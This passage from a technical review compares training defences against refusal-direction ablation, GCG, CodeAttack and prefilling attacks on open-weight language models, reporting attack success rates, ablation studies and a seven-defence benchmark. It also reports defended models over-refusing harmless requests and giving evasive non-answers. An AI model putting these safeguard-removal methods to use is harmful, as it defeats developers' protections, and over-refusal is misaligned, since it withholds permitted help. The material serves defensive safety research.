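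Most of Llama-2's shortfall comes from removing a new direction, which still succeeded 36.9% of the time. On Mistral, CodeAttack succeeded 73.5% of the time, hardly less than after plain refusal training. This may be because Mistral's refusal was weaker to begin with. The original model answered more than a third of the harmful requests without any attack, and Xie and colleagues had to take the old direction for Mistral from a version that had already gone through refusal training. They give no results for removing a new direction on Mistral.

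CodeAttack almost never succeeded against the other three models. However, Xie and colleagues do not report how these models respond to harmless programming tasks in the same format, so some may have learned to refuse the format itself.

The GCG figures are less precise than they look. Xie and colleagues say they used 100 requests, but every GCG rate in their main tables is an even number, which suggests they used 50. A rate of 2% would then be a single success. The gap between DeepRefusal and refusal training with harmful openings was still large when they repeated GCG on Llama-3 with three random seeds. The average rates were 3% for DeepRefusal and 50% for the other method.

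On Llama-3, LAT did as well as DeepRefusal against GCG (2.0% attack success) and prefilling (0.0%), but CodeAttack succeeded 49.2% of the time and removing a new direction succeeded 91.0% of the time. Circuit breakers, which train a model to disrupt its own activations when they start to lead towards harmful output, also did well on Llama-3 against GCG, prefilling and removal of the new direction, but removing the old direction succeeded 48.0% of the time.

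### What each ingredient contributes

Xie and colleagues also trained Llama-3 with parts of the method left out or changed. The first four rows below show every combination of the two ingredients. For the last two, they changed how they obtained the direction.

| Training on Llama-3 8B | CodeAttack | GCG | Old direction | New direction | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ingredient | 58.8 | 62.0 | 70.8 | 83.5 | 82.7 |
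| Harmful openings only | 46.7 | 50.0 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 3.0 |
| Ablation only | 5.2 | 50.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 83.7 |
| Both (DeepRefusal) | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A separate direction per layer | 6.7 | 68.0 | 74.5 | 77.4 | 0.4 |
| Directions recomputed in training | 7.5 | 14.0 | 69.3 | 75.8 | 76.2 |

Ablation provides all the protection against direction removal, but the protection against prefilling comes entirely from the harmful openings. With ablation alone, prefilling attacks still succeeded 83.7% of the time, about the same as with refusal training. Yu and colleagues never tested ReFAT against prefilling. If ReFAT behaves like ablation alone does here, it offers no protection against that attack.

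Resistance to CodeAttack comes mainly from ablation, which lowered the attack's success rate from 58.8% to 5.2%. Harmful openings lowered it only to 46.7%. Chua and colleagues found that CodeAttack suppresses both the refusal and the harmfulness signals before the reply begins, so the size of ablation's effect is a little surprising. DeepRefusal also applies ablation at the reply's tokens, which may train the model to detect harm as it generates the reply.

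GCG is the only attack that requires training with both harmful openings and ablation to stop. Either one alone left its success rate at 50%, while together they reduced it to 2%. If they worked independently, each would have cut the rate by about a fifth, and the combination would have left it near 40%. This is probably because a GCG suffix both makes an agreeable opening more likely and weakens the refusal signal that might otherwise stop the model after that opening. Training only on harmful openings teaches the model to recover with its refusal signal intact, and training only with ablation gives it no practice recovering from a harmful opening. DeepRefusal's loss combines the two conditions in the same example.

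This interaction is not general. On Gemma, harmful openings alone had already reduced GCG's success rate to 2%.

### How often to remove the direction

Xie and colleagues varied the probability p on Llama-3, keeping the harmful openings throughout. They measured over-refusal on 200 harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench that the models had not seen in training.

| p | Chance of removal (p²) | CodeAttack | GCG | Old direction | New direction | Over-refusal |
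|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 46.7 | 50.0 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 14.0 | 34.0 | 56.6 | 79.7 | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.8 | 22.0 | 11.1 | 73.5 | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 49.5% |

At p = 0.1, training removes the feature at only 1% of layer-token positions, yet CodeAttack's success rate falls by more than two thirds. Each removal erases all of the feature that earlier layers have written to the residual stream, and with 32 layers, about 28% of tokens undergo at least one removal.

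The row for p = 0.3 shows the risk of using a fixed direction. Attacks that removed the old direction succeeded only 11.1% of the time, so the model had largely stopped depending on it. But refusal had moved to a new direction, which an attacker could find by repeating the same calculation on the defended model. Attacks that removed this new direction succeeded 73.5% of the time.

At p = 0.5 this weakness nearly disappears on Llama-3, and the paper does not explain why the change is so abrupt. Heavier ablation may lead the model to spread the signal over several directions, but Xie and colleagues did not measure this. The two published figures for removing a new direction at this setting differ slightly (0.2% in the main results and 3.3% here), presumably because they come from separate runs.

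Llama-2 shows the same pattern at p = 0.5, with 0.0% for the old direction and 36.9% for the new one. Plain refusal training had already moved Llama-2's refusal direction, so ablation does not account for all of the gap. A higher p might have closed the gap, but the experiments with other values cover only Llama-3.

### Over-refusal and general ability

Llama-3 refused more harmless requests with more ablation. The refusal rate was 20.0% with no ablation, 28.5% at p = 0.5 and 49.5% at p = 1. With 200 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about three points, so the first increase is modest evidence of an effect, while the second is too large to be explained by sampling error.

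One possible cause is a mismatch between training and use. At p = 1, the model never trains with its original refusal signal present, so it cannot learn from the harmless examples to limit that signal. After training, the ablation stops and the original signal returns, adding to whatever the model learned to use instead. At lower values of p, the model trains with at least some of its normal activations.

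The trade-off looks different on the other models, as the next table shows. MT-Bench scores are out of ten.

| Model | MT-Bench, original | MT-Bench, refusal training | MT-Bench, DeepRefusal | Over-refusal, refusal training | Over-refusal, with harmful openings | Over-refusal, DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 6.89 | 6.27 | 5.94 | 39.5% | 20.0% | 29.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 5.09 | 4.82 | 4.71 | 51.0% | 43.0% | 21.5% |
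| Mistral 7B | 6.55 | 5.33 | 5.65 | 33.0% | 36.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 5.40 | 4.47 | 4.63 | 20.0% | 28.5% | 30.5% |

Adding ablation to harmful openings halved over-refusal on Llama-2 and cut it to less than a quarter on Mistral, but hardly changed it on Gemma. The rise in over-refusal with p on Llama-3 therefore doesn't hold for every model. Xie and colleagues do not give over-refusal rates for the original models, so these figures can't show how much the defence itself changes over-refusal. They also can't be compared with the XSTest results for ReFAT, which used different prompts and judges. In this test, a language model classifies the replies and counts gibberish and off-topic answers as refusals.

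MT-Bench scores fell on every model, with the largest drop on Llama-3, from 6.89 to 5.94. Refusal training alone produced about two thirds of that drop, and on Mistral and Gemma, DeepRefusal scored slightly higher than refusal training alone. Most of the damage to open-ended answers therefore seems to come from the fine-tuning itself. The harmless examples may be part of the cause, because they come from UltraChat, whose replies were written by another chatbot. When Qi and colleagues trained a model on its own answers to harmless instructions, its win rate against a reference model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. But ReFAT also used UltraChat and lost much less on MT-Bench, though with a different judge, so the data can't be the whole explanation.

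Scores on tests with fixed answers changed little. MMLU changed by less than a point on all four models. On GSM8k, a set of school math problems, Llama-3 fell from 75.4 to 72.4 and Gemma rose from 27.9 to 32.5. Xie and colleagues contrast this with a steep fall for circuit breakers on Llama-3, but they report identical circuit-breaker scores for Llama-3 and Mistral (58.82 on MMLU and 42.84 on GSM8k). This is probably a copying error, so the comparison is unreliable.

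### A fixed direction or a recomputed one?

In one variant, Xie and colleagues recomputed the refusal direction during training, following ReFAT. Removing a new direction then succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the fixed direction. Yu and colleagues reported 10.4% for ReFAT on the same base model. The poor result from recomputing is odd, because recomputing is supposed to stop the model from moving its refusal signal to where ablation can't remove it.

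The two papers' success rates aren't directly comparable. Before any defence, direction removal succeeded 92.5% of the time in Xie and colleagues' tests and 53.3% in Yu and colleagues'. Yu and colleagues averaged three judges' scores and reset the feature to its harmless mean, whereas Xie and colleagues projected it out. But ReFAT cut the original success rate by about four fifths and the recomputed variant cut it by less than a fifth, so the difference in starting rates alone doesn't explain the gap.

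The variant may also have lacked the harmful openings. Prefilling succeeded against it 76.2% of the time, close to the 83.7% for ablation alone, but at most 3% of the time against every Llama-3 model that was certainly trained on harmful openings. If the openings were missing, the variant should be compared with ablation alone. In that comparison, the fixed direction is much better against direction removal, at 0.0%, but worse against GCG, at 50% compared with 14% for the recomputed direction. If the openings were present, the run had a more general problem. Its MT-Bench score of 5.09, the lowest of any Llama-3 variant, also suggests a general problem.

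The variant with a separate direction for each layer is more informative. It kept its resistance to prefilling, so it clearly included the harmful openings, yet removing a new direction still succeeded 77.4% of the time. Recomputing may therefore not have caused the failure. ReFAT also uses a separate direction for each layer, and if the recomputed variant did the same, the separate directions could explain its result.

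Using a separate direction for each layer could fail in DeepRefusal but work in ReFAT because DeepRefusal leaves gaps between removals. ReFAT ablates about 25 layers in a row, so it removes each layer's version of the refusal signal. DeepRefusal ablates a given token only about once every four layers. If it removes layer 10's direction and the next removal is at layer 14, any part of the signal outside layer 10's direction passes through the layers between untouched. Using a single direction for all layers avoids this mismatch.

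Each defence was also tested against the attack most like its own training. Yu and colleagues used one direction per layer to train and attack ReFAT, while Xie and colleagues used one direction for the whole model to train and attack DeepRefusal. The two DeepRefusal variants that failed were the ones trained differently. Neither group ran both attacks on both defences, which would show how much each result depends on the match between training and attack. Yu and colleagues also trained with more than twice as many harmful examples and with LoRA matrices of eight times the rank. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence against ReFAT, though it is good evidence for using a fixed direction within DeepRefusal's own set-up.

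### Other directions and other languages

A model trained against one direction might fail when the attacker constructs the direction differently. Xie and colleagues tested this on Llama-3 with three further constructions. Two come from Wollschläger and colleagues' work on concept cones, one using perpendicular directions and the other representationally independent ones. The third uses the direction perpendicular to a linear classifier's boundary between harmful and harmless activations. DeepRefusal reduced the attacks' success rates from 90.6% to 0.0%, from 46.8% to 0.0%, and from 66.9% to 1.3%, in that order.

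These results make it unlikely that Llama-3 had merely moved its refusal signal to another easily found direction. However, they cover only Llama-3, one of the two models on which DeepRefusal did best. Llama-2 would have been a harder test, because a plain difference in means still worked on it more than a third of the time.

An attacker can also remove several directions in sequence. *Decoy Direction Optimization* describes an attack that repeatedly computes the difference in means and removes it, keeping the earlier removals active each time. On Llama-3 8B, the best trained defence in the paper's comparison still failed 58% of the time in the worst case. The comparison included ReFAT and LAT but not DeepRefusal. Because DeepRefusal trains against a single direction, repeated removal is an obvious test, but it has not yet been done.

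Xie and colleagues also checked whether the defence works in languages other than English, where ReFAT had shown some weakness. They used 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, in each of five languages: Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam. The original Llama-3 gave harmful answers to 20% to 29% of the requests, depending on the language, while the defended version did so for less than 1%. The defence lowered Mistral's rate in French from 57.3% to 4.6%, and no defended model exceeded 6% in any language.

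The gain in these languages is encouraging because the training data were mostly English. But there is no refusal-training baseline in these languages, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from ablation. Xie and colleagues also did not measure over-refusal in them. The requests were also direct translations, whereas the failures Yu and colleagues found came from GCG suffixes.

In April 2026, Xie and colleagues released their defended Llama-3 model and reported that a popular automated abliteration tool could not remove its safeguards without a collapse in performance. An outside developer, Wangzhang Wu, then reported that abliteration made the same model comply with 89% of harmful AdvBench requests. Both reports can be true only if the edited model had lost much of its ability, and an attack success rate doesn't measure that loss.

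## Abliteration-resistant tuning: simulating an edit to the weights

ReFAT and DeepRefusal remove the refusal direction from a model's activations during training. An attacker who has downloaded a model can instead abliterate it, which permanently removes the direction from the weights. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses this edit as the simulated attack in training. Its defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), tries the edit at every layer, keeps the most damaging one, and trains the edited model not to give harmful answers. ART roughly halved the success rate of abliteration on one small model, but the attack still succeeded on about half of the requests or more in every test.

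### Safeguards built for a different attack

Anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it on harmful examples, and several safeguards try to defend against this. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which simulates harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to stay safe afterwards. SEAM, from *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), trains the model so that harmful fine-tuning ruins its general abilities. But a model may already have learned harmful information before its safety training, in which case an attacker only needs to stop it refusing.

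Kuo and colleagues therefore tried abliteration on models with these safeguards. On Llama-3.1 8B, it raised the rate of harmful answers to requests in the BeaverTails safety dataset from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR. TAR was much more resistant, but it had also cut the model's MMLU score from 68.0 to 47.4, so part of its resistance may come from making the model less capable. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a separate evaluation, also found that safeguards against harmful fine-tuning did poorly when an attacker ablated refusal.

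### One training step

ART works as follows:

1. Take a batch of harmful prompts with harmful answers and a batch of harmless prompts with ordinary answers.
2. Compute the difference in means at the last prompt token of every layer.
3. For each layer in turn, make a temporary copy of the model in which that layer can't write along its own refusal direction. Measure how far this lowers the loss on the harmful answers.
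4. Keep the copy with the largest drop.
5. Update the original weights so that this copy finds the harmful answers less likely, while the unedited model still gives the ordinary answers.

The edit applies to the matrices that carry the output of the layer's attention and MLP blocks:

W′ = W(I − α r̂r̂ᵀ)

Here I is the identity matrix and α sets the strength, with α = 1 removing the direction completely. Arditi and colleagues put r̂r̂ᵀ on the other side of W. Kuo and colleagues say their version removes the direction from the layer's input, but this can't be right for the MLP, because its output matrix in Llama-3.1 8B takes 14,336 input values and r̂ has only 4,096 entries. The formula does work if vectors are rows instead of columns, in which case it removes the direction from the layer's output, as Arditi and colleagues' version does.

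A more important difference is that Arditi and colleagues edit every matrix that writes to the residual stream, while ART edits one layer. If four layers each add 1 to the refusal feature, the full edit leaves 0, but editing one layer at α = 1 leaves about 3. ART therefore trains against a weaker edit than usual, although it picks the layer where that edit does the most harm.

The loss has two parts:

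L = −γ₁ · log(CE(edited model, harmful answers) + ε) + γ₂ · CE(original model, ordinary answers)

CE is the cross-entropy, the average negative log probability of the tokens in the answer. The constant ε is small, and the weights γ₁ and γ₂ are 1 and 2. Minimising the first part raises the cross-entropy of the harmful answers. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that maximising cross-entropy directly can make training diverge. The logarithm in ART reduces this risk because it weakens the push to raise cross-entropy as cross-entropy grows. The push is ten times as strong at a cross-entropy of 1, where a typical token has a probability of 37%, as it is at 10, where the probability is about 0.005%.

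Kuo and colleagues also approximate the gradient by computing it for the edited weights and applying it to the original ones, as if the edit were a fixed offset. TAR handles its simulated fine-tuning similarly. In the edited layer, part of the update may change what the layer writes along r̂, and the next edit would erase that change. The gradient also ignores how the refusal direction changes with the weights.

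The paper is unclear about whether ART trains on refusals, because it uses one symbol for both refusals and harmless examples. The symbol almost certainly means harmless examples here. If it meant refusals, the refusal direction would be zero, because a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request share a prompt and so have identical activations at the last prompt token. Kuo and colleagues also say they left out the alignment data that TAR and SEAM use, because it made the model refuse more harmless requests.

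### How ART differs from ReFAT

| | ReFAT | ART |
|---|---|---|
| What training perturbs | Activations on harmful prompts | Weights of one layer |
| Which layers | A fixed range, usually the last three quarters | The single layer where the edit helps harmful answers most |
| What training changes | Makes refusals more likely | Makes harmful answers less likely |

An edit to the weights affects every prompt and every token, including the tokens of the reply. But ART's loss measures ordinary answers only on the unedited model, so it doesn't train the edited model to stay useful. The model could meet the training goal by becoming useless when someone abliterates it. A developer might welcome that, but Kuo and colleagues don't report how well ART models perform on ordinary tasks after abliteration.

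Choosing the worst layer restores a small part of the search that ReFAT removed. It takes about one extra forward pass per layer, but Kuo and colleagues repeat the choice only every ten steps, so on a 32-layer model it adds an average of about three forward passes per harmful example. Including the update, ART needs roughly 5 passes per harmful example, compared with 2.5 for ReFAT and 22 for CAT. The estimate of the direction may be poor, though, because the printed algorithm computes it from the current training batch of only 4 examples, while Yu and colleagues use 32 prompts of each kind.

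Raising the probability of a refusal has a different effect from lowering the probability of a harmful answer. If a refusal reaches a probability of 0.9, all other replies together have at most 0.1. If training instead makes one harmful answer very unlikely, some of its probability could move to another harmful answer or to nonsense. Unlike ReFAT, ART needs harmful answers to train on.

One advantage of training on harmful answers is that the model also learns not to continue a harmful answer that has already begun, which is the situation prefilling exploits. It learns this because the cross-entropy covers every token of the answer, given the tokens before it.

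### Results on Gemma 3 1B

Kuo and colleagues applied ART for 200 steps to Gemma 3 1B and to versions of it that already had SEAM or TAR. The training data came from a set of human preference comparisons that Anthropic released. The table shows attack success rates (%) on BeaverTails, as judged by HarmBench's classifier.

| Gemma 3 1B | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
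| Original | 6 | 20 | 93 | 96 |
| ART | 0 | 5 | 49 | 67 |
| SEAM | 7 | 16 | 80 | 76 |
| SEAM with ART | 0 | 2 | 64 | 68 |
| TAR | 5 | 4 | 76 | 66 |
| TAR with ART | 0 | 1 | 55 | 56 |

ART lowered every attack success rate in the table. Kuo and colleagues present it as an addition to other safeguards, but it worked best against abliteration on its own. The attack succeeded 49% of the time against ART alone, 55% against TAR with ART, and 64% against SEAM with ART. When the attacker also used prefilling, the success rate rose to 67% against ART alone and was lower against TAR with ART.

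The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 20% to 5%, which fits the idea that ART teaches the model to stop partway through a harmful answer. When Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B with ablation but without harmful openings, prefilling still succeeded 83.7% of the time. The comparison is loose because prefilling was a much weaker attack on the original Gemma model than on Llama-3.

Kuo and colleagues don't train a control model to make harmful answers less likely without simulating the edit, so it isn't clear how much the edit itself contributes. SEAM comes closest, since its loss applies nearly the same logarithmic term to the unedited model. Abliteration still succeeded against SEAM 80% of the time, which suggests that the simulated edit matters, although SEAM differs in other ways too. Kuo and colleagues also don't test GCG, PAIR or other prompt-based jailbreaks, so their results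 don't show whether simulating a weight edit protects against attacks on the prompt, as ReFAT does.

### Results on Llama-3.1 8B

Kuo and colleagues ran ART on the larger model for 1,000 steps and also tested harmful fine-tuning. They again measured these success rates on BeaverTails requests, but used a different judge, BeaverDam-7B.

| Llama-3.1 8B | Harmful fine-tuning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
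| Original | 76.6% | 99% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| SEAM with ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| TAR with ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART alone gave no protection against fine-tuning. An attacker with the weights can use whichever attack works better, so ART alone lowers the attacker's best success rate from 99% to 76.8%. TAR with ART lowers it to 67%, the best result of the six. SEAM barely reduced the success of harmful fine-tuning, the attack it was designed to stop.

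Test conditions also strongly affect the results for TAR. Abliteration succeeded against TAR on Llama-3.1 8B 26% of the time in the earlier BeaverTails test and 83% of the time in this one. The judge changed from HarmBench's classifier to BeaverDam-7B, and the test requests may have differed too. In one comparison in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), the choice of judge and cutoff changed which model looked safer. Comparisons within one of Kuo and colleagues' tables are therefore more reliable than comparisons across tables.

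### Harmless requests and answer quality

Kuo and colleagues measured how ART affects refusals and answer quality on Alpaca instructions, but only for Gemma 3 1B. They measured quality with ROUGE-L, which scores how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer.

| Gemma 3 1B | Harmless requests refused | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 25.8 |
| ART | 11.0% | 24.9 |
| SEAM | 3.0% | 27.9 |
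| SEAM with ART | 9.0% | 29.1 |
| TAR | 13.5% | 27.1 |
| TAR with ART | 5.0% | 28.9 |

Kuo and colleagues call the loss of usefulness modest, and the ROUGE-L scores support this, but refusing 11% of ordinary instructions is a serious problem for a chat model. Alpaca requests rarely sound dangerous, so the rate could be higher on a test like XSTest. The count also relies on stock refusal phrases, so it would miss vague replies that avoid the question. Such replies are a likely failure for a model trained not to give harmful answers but not shown what to write instead.

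For TAR, by contrast, adding ART cut refusals of harmless requests by more than half. ART's training on ordinary answers may have undone some of the damage from TAR.

### Counting a request as broken if any edit works

Kuo and colleagues' main abliteration results all use a generous definition of a successful attack. They edit one layer at a time at three strengths, which gives 96 configurations for a 32-layer model, and count an attack on a request as successful if any configuration produces a harmful answer. They also report results on Llama-3.1 8B with fewer configurations, including ones chosen in advance by their success on separate requests.

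| Attack success rate | One at random | One chosen | Ten chosen | Any of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, BeaverTails | 4% | 58% | 70% | 73% |
| TAR, BeaverTails | 5% | 6% | 15% | 26% |
| SEAM, AdvBench | 4% | 84% | 96% | 96% |
| TAR, AdvBench | 13% | 30% | 52% | 68% |

The rate for one chosen configuration is closest to the risk from a single edited model that someone shares online. The rate for any of the 96 configurations applies to a determined attacker who tries every version and can recognise a good answer. The two rates are fairly close for SEAM, but for TAR on BeaverTails the any-of-96 rate is more than four times the single-configuration rate.

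Successful attempts against SEAM on BeaverTails are concentrated in a few configurations. One well-chosen edit breaks 58% of requests, and all 96 attempts together break 73%. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, 96 attempts would break 98%.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain why such rates can't be compared with results from a single attempt. They discuss a study that reported 89% success for its own attack, which had 392 chances per request, and 31% for GCG, which had one. They also found that repeating plain requests to Llama-2 7B up to 50 times, with very random sampling, produced a success rate of 83%. Much of an attack's apparent strength can therefore come from the number of attempts.

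Mistakes by the judge add up in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 96 safe replies 62% of the time. The problem was probably smaller in the BeaverTails test of TAR, where the total of 26% would allow an independent error rate of at most about 0.3%. But the paper gives two different figures, 33% and 77%, for what appears to be the same test of TAR on HarmBench, which is a reason for some caution about its other totals.

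This scoring can also hide improvement. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, which gives 78 configurations. If attempts were independent, a fall from 93% to 49% would mean each attempt's success rate fell from about 3.4% to 0.9%, a reduction of nearly three quarters. Attempts aren't independent, so this is only an illustration. Kuo and colleagues don't report how well a single chosen edit works against ART, which would be more useful.

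ART's 49% and ReFAT's 10.4% come from different tests, so they don't show that ReFAT is the stronger defence. Yu and colleagues tested a different model with one ablation attack and averaged the results from three judges. Counting any success among 78 attempts makes ART look worse, but each of those attempts edits only one layer, while Yu and colleagues' attack changes the activations at every layer. It isn't clear which test is harder. Brugere and colleagues later tested both defences with the same attacks and judge. ART's average combined score for safety and usefulness was 0.556, compared with 0.469 for undefended models.

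## The 2026 comparison of seven defences on eight models

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own defence, with their own choice of models, attacks and judges. In 2026, Brugere and colleagues at J.P. Morgan tested seven defences, including ReFAT and ART, against the same five attacks on eight models. ReFAT did worse on average than no defence, though the individual results were more mixed. The same paper also introduces INSEP, the rival method that ranked first.

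### Models, defences and attacks

The models have 1 to 14 billion parameters and come from the Llama, OLMo, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Phi families. Brugere and colleagues applied every defence themselves rather than using published checkpoints.

Four of the defences target abliteration: ReFAT, ART, INSEP and AMRA. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) introduced AMRA, which replaces the refusal signal with small random vectors and then edits the later layers so that they still respond to it. The other three, LAT, circuit breakers and Booster (a method for resisting harmful fine-tuning), protect safety training more broadly. The comparison did not include DeepRefusal.

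Four of the attacks edit the weights:

- Plain ablation projects one difference-in-means direction out of every layer.
- Affine editing removes the same direction but includes a constant offset, as Marshall and colleagues proposed.
- Self-organising-map ablation removes several directions, each fitted to a different cluster of harmful prompts.
- Heretic, an open-source tool, searches for the edit that removes the most refusals while changing the model's other behaviour least.

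The fifth attack is prefilling. For the first three attacks, the attacker also tries taking the direction from different layers and keeps the layer that leaves the fewest refusals, with a penalty for changing the output on harmless prompts.

Brugere and colleagues trained each defence three times on each model. They tested each run with the first three attacks on three samples of prompts, and with Heretic and prefilling once each, for a total of 33 measurements per defence on each model. ReFAT's results hardly varied between training runs, with a standard error below 0.03 on every model, so an unlucky run can't explain them.

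### How the composite score works

A version of StrongReject trained as a classifier scores each reply to a harmful request from 0 to 1. The average is the harm score, which measures how harmful the replies are and is therefore not quite an attack success rate. A second model judges whether replies are coherent, whether they answer the question directly, and how often the defended model refuses harmless requests. The composite combines these scores with MMLU:

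composite = (1 − mean harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / undefended MMLU)

ReFAT's result on Qwen2.5 7B shows how this works. Its harm scores under the five attacks average

(0.734 + 0.769 + 0.604 + 0.847 + 0.528) / 5 = 0.696

It refuses 3.9% of harmless requests, so its lowest quality score is 0.961. Its MMLU score is the same as the undefended model's. The composite is therefore (1 − 0.696) × 0.961 × 1 = 0.292, compared with 0.470 for the undefended model.

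| Qwen2.5 7B | Plain ablation | Affine editing | Map ablation | Heretic | Prefilling | Mean harm | Lowest quality score | MMLU kept | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.801 | 0.576 | 0.197 | 0.847 | 0.101 | 0.504 | 0.949 | 1.00 | 0.470 |
| ReFAT | 0.734 | 0.769 | 0.604 | 0.847 | 0.528 | 0.696 | 0.961 | 1.00 | 0.292 |
| ART | 0.160 | 0.374 | 0.321 | 0.598 | 0.302 | 0.351 | 0.942 | 0.99 | 0.607 |
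| AMRA | 0.041 | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.048 | 0.117 | 0.063 | 0.527 | 0.85 | 0.419 |
| INSEP | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.076 | 0.171 | 0.022 | 0.075 | 0.936 | 1.00 | 0.865 |

AMRA has the lowest mean harm in this table, but only about half of its replies answer the question, and it has lost 15% of its MMLU score. A harm classifier counts nonsense as safe because it contains no harmful answer. LAT also achieved low harm at the expense of usefulness in the benchmark. It brought harm on Llama-3.2 1B down to 0.003, but the model then refused 87% of harmless requests. Truong had already found a large loss with AMRA on one model, Gemma-2 9B, whose score on school mathematics fell from 56.2% to 33.6%.

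### ReFAT's results depend on how one counts the attacks

The table gives the composite in two forms. The average form uses mean harm over the five attacks, and the worst-case form uses the highest harm from any one attack on each model.

| Model | Undefended, average | ReFAT, average | ART, average | INSEP, average | Undefended, worst case | ReFAT, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.376 | 0.436 | 0.602 | 0.833 | 0.158 | 0.337 |
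| OLMo-2 1B | 0.512 | 0.426 | 0.608 | 0.837 | 0.186 | 0.286 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.660 | 0.512 | 0.667 | 0.850 | 0.141 | 0.317 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.251 | 0.373 | 0.614 | 0.629 | 0.101 | 0.246 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.470 | 0.292 | 0.607 | 0.865 | 0.145 | 0.147 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.527 | 0.379 | 0.452 | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.159 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.618 | 0.293 | 0.527 | 0.734 | 0.144 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.339 | 0.417 | 0.370 | 0.831 | 0.068 | 0.173 |
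| Mean | 0.469 | 0.391 | 0.556 | 0.799 | 0.170 | 0.230 |

On the average form, ReFAT scores lower than no defence on five of the eight models. On the worst-case form, it scores lower only on OLMo-2 13B and is practically tied with no defence on Qwen2.5 7B.

On Phi-4, ReFAT greatly raised the average harm score even though it slightly lowered the highest one. Without a defence, plain ablation, affine editing and prefilling scored only about 0.1, while Heretic reached 0.840. After ReFAT, all five attacks scored between 0.51 and 0.82.

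Which form matters depends on the attacker. Someone who has the weights can run Heretic, and ReFAT gave a little protection against it, lowering its mean harm across models from 0.820 to 0.704. Someone who can only control the start of the reply would have gained from ReFAT, which raised harm under prefilling on seven of the eight models, including from 0.101 to 0.528 on Qwen2.5 7B.

Under plain ablation, mean harm rose from 0.455 to 0.643. This is ReFAT's most disappointing result, because its training simulates that kind of attack.

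ART did better. Its average composite was 0.556, close to circuit breakers' 0.563, and its worst-case composite of 0.403 was second only to INSEP's. But ART sometimes lowers harm by evading the question. On Llama-3.2 1B, only 67% of its replies were direct. An ART model asked how to write a controversial blog headline replied that it wasn't sure what the user meant. Brugere and colleagues checked 163 such non-answers to harmful requests by asking the model to continue or by repeating the request. None of the follow-ups produced a harmful answer, and 159 produced the same reply word for word.

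### Why ReFAT did so badly

ReFAT's training data contain no replies that begin harmfully, so its weakness against prefilling is partly expected. When Brugere and colleagues added such examples to ReFAT's training on Qwen2.5 7B, harm under prefilling fell from 0.532 to 0.199, still about twice the undefended model's 0.101. The missing examples can explain why ReFAT fails to help, but something else in the fine-tuning must have made the model more vulnerable to prefilling. Ordinary refusal training had a similar effect on Llama-2 in Xie and colleagues' tests. Prefilling isn't the main reason for ReFAT's low average. Without it, ReFAT's mean composite is 0.371, compared with 0.432 for undefended models.

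Poor settings may also have contributed to ReFAT's shortfall. The main comparison used Yu and colleagues' published ablation settings. A search over 100 configurations on Qwen2.5 7B raised ReFAT's composite from 0.291 to 0.398, still below the undefended model's 0.503 in the main comparison. The search varied the probability and strength of ablation, the share of layers and the size of the LoRA matrices, but not the learning rate or the training data. It measured harm only under affine editing and prefilling, so it could have missed a configuration that does well against the other attacks. Poor tuning probably explains part of the shortfall on this model, but not all of it.

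Differences between the models don't explain much either. On Mistral 7B, the closest match to the models in the original paper, ReFAT lowered the harm score under plain ablation only from 0.720 to 0.588, whereas Yu and colleagues reported a fall in attack success from 85.6% to 21.1%.

A difference in the attack seems more important. Yu and colleagues trained ReFAT with a separate direction for each layer and attacked it the same way. Plain ablation in the benchmark uses a single direction, taken from a layer the attacker has searched for, and removes it everywhere. *Decoy Direction Optimization* tested ReFAT on six other models with one direction per layer, and ReFAT often did very well. The attack figures below are success rates averaged over three judges.

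| Model | Ablation, undefended | Ablation, ReFAT | MT-Bench, undefended | MT-Bench, ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 85.1% | 4.4% | 7.89 | 7.37 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 84.9% | 0.0% | 7.92 | 6.60 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.7% | 8.4% | 6.78 | 6.12 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 66.5% | 7.4% | 8.35 | 7.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3% | 57.6% | 7.51 | 6.58 |
| GLM-4 9B | 87.0% | 52.9% | 7.78 | 2.84 |

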